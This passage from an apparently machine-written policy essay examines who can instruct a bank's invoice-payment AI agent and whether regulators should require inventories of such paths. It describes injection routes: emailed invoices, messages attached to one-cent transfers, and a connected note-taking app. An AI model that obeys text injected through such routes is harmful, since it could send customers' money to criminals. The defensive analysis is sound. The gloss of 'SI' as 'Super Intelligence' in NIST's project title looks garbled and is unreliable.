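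The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In mid-November, NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), had a summary of the responses but no practical guidelines, and NIST was still deciding the project's scope. Even a finished standard would be voluntary for most companies. It would help a bank identify which agent made a payment, and perhaps for whom, but the bank would still have to find out whose text had influenced the agent.

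### A bank's payment agent

Suppose a bank in the EU has an agent that pays invoices for small businesses. It reads emailed invoices, compares them with the customer's records and recent transfers, and releases payments of up to €20,000 without approval.

This agent would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act, because making payments is not one of the listed uses. It would be high-risk if the bank also let it assess whether a self-employed customer could borrow money to cover a bill. The table covers the case where the bank does this and the high-risk rules already apply. It also reflects DORA's requirements to keep inventories of the bank's own systems and control access to them.

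| Who can instruct the agent | What existing duties would bring to light | What they would leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 payments staff, through a chat window | Their accounts, and the people assigned to oversee the agent | Little |
| Nine people who can write to the prompt database | Their database accounts | That these accounts can change the agent's standing instructions |
| The model's supplier | The company and its contract | How many of its staff can change the model's instructions |
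| The supplier's cloud host | The company, if the service supports a critical or important function | What the host's staff can change |
| Anyone who emails an invoice | The mailbox, as one of the bank's systems | That the public can put text in front of the agent |
| Anyone who sends the customer a transfer | The transfer | That the agent reads the message attached to it |
| The maker of a note-taking app that an employee connected to the customer records | Perhaps nothing, because there is no contract | The app, and everyone who can use its access |

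The duties work well for staff and contracted suppliers, but they are weakest for the three paths at the bottom of the table, two of which are open to the public. For example, a stranger could reach the AI system by sending a customer one cent with a message attached, and every register the bank has to keep might still be correct without listing that path.

The AI Act's logs might help after an incident if the bank chose to record the source of each piece of text.

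Much of the missing information is a link between records the bank already has. Its list of systems contains the mailbox, and its access records contain the nine database accounts, but neither shows which agents read from those systems. Adding that field would let the bank start from each agent and search backward. The bank would still have to look for the note-taking app in the platform's list of connected apps.

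### Whether the law should require a list of instructors

Accountability is a good reason for such a duty. If the payment agent sends money to a criminal, the bank can easily name the employee responsible for the agent, but it may be much harder to name anyone who decided that strangers' transfer messages should reach it. If the bank were required to keep a list, someone would have to make that decision and put their name to it before any money was lost.

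The list would also speed up the response to an incident. When a supplier reports a theft, as Drift's maker did, the bank needs to know which agents that supplier can reach and which credentials to revoke. If regulators learned from summaries that one company could change the instructions of payment agents at 60 banks, they would also have reason to supervise that company closely. DORA registers already help them identify critical suppliers in a similar way.

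A bank with 150 agents and an average of 12 access paths to each would need 1,800 records. Writing them at 20 minutes each would take 600 hours, and two five-minute reviews of each record a year would add 300 hours annually. Finding the paths would take more time. A large bank can manage this work, but small firms may produce the kind of partial entries that the IRS accepted. CISA's guide describes even a list of open ports and services as "extremely time consuming to develop and maintain".

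A more serious objection is that a recording duty could give false assurance, and evidence from existing inventories supports this. Regulators can easily check whether a form is complete, so firms will focus on completing it. The duty could even discourage searching, because a bank that searches thoroughly will have to report more unauthorised paths than a careless one.

These objections apply more to a broad duty to submit complete lists than to a narrower rule. Such a rule could cover only agents that can do serious or irreversible harm, such as those that move money or control machinery. The operator would keep the detailed list and give the regulator a summary like the hospital's coverage report. Inspectors would choose a few agents, trace their access paths independently and compare the results with the list. The rule should also not penalize operators for paths they found and closed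 themselves.

Nobody has tried a rule like this, and GAO's audits suggest it would work badly without money for inspectors. It would still be better than relying on current registers, which can be correct and complete by their own standards yet omit the person who instructed the agent.

### Protecting the inventory itself

An accurate inventory would save an attacker weeks of work because it shows which sources the public can write to, what each agent can do and which paths nobody has tested lately. The NCSC calls an industrial operator's record of its systems a "high-value target" and warns that individually harmless facts can reveal a way in when combined.

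The strongest reason against sending full lists to a regulator is that one theft could then expose hundreds of banks. GAO suggested a useful compromise for the IRS's criminal investigators, who could describe sensitive tools broadly in the general inventory and keep the details in a separate one. A bank could likewise give most staff a general list of agents and their owners, and restrict who can see the map of access paths.

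NCSC recommends giving access only to people who need the information for their work, and requiring a second proof of identity for the most valuable records. Contracts should restrict what outside parties do with any part of the inventory they receive. The bank should apply the same limits to its agents, since an agent that could search the inventory might be tricked into revealing it.

The bank also has to protect the inventory from tampering. An intruder who could edit it might mark their own path as authorised or delete its entry. Restricting editing, keeping every version and using digital signatures, as the NCSC advises, would make this harder to do unnoticed. Responders need to be able to read the inventory when the network is down or a criminal has encrypted it, so the bank needs a protected copy that doesn't depend on its normal login system.

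A stolen copy of the inventory becomes less useful as paths change. If a fifth of paths closed every two months, as in the hospital example, and all were equally likely to close, only about a quarter (0.8⁶) of those listed would still work after a year. In practice, these would include old paths that nobody remembers to close. After a theft, the bank should therefore start with the oldest entries and those open to the public, and replace any credentials the inventory identifies.
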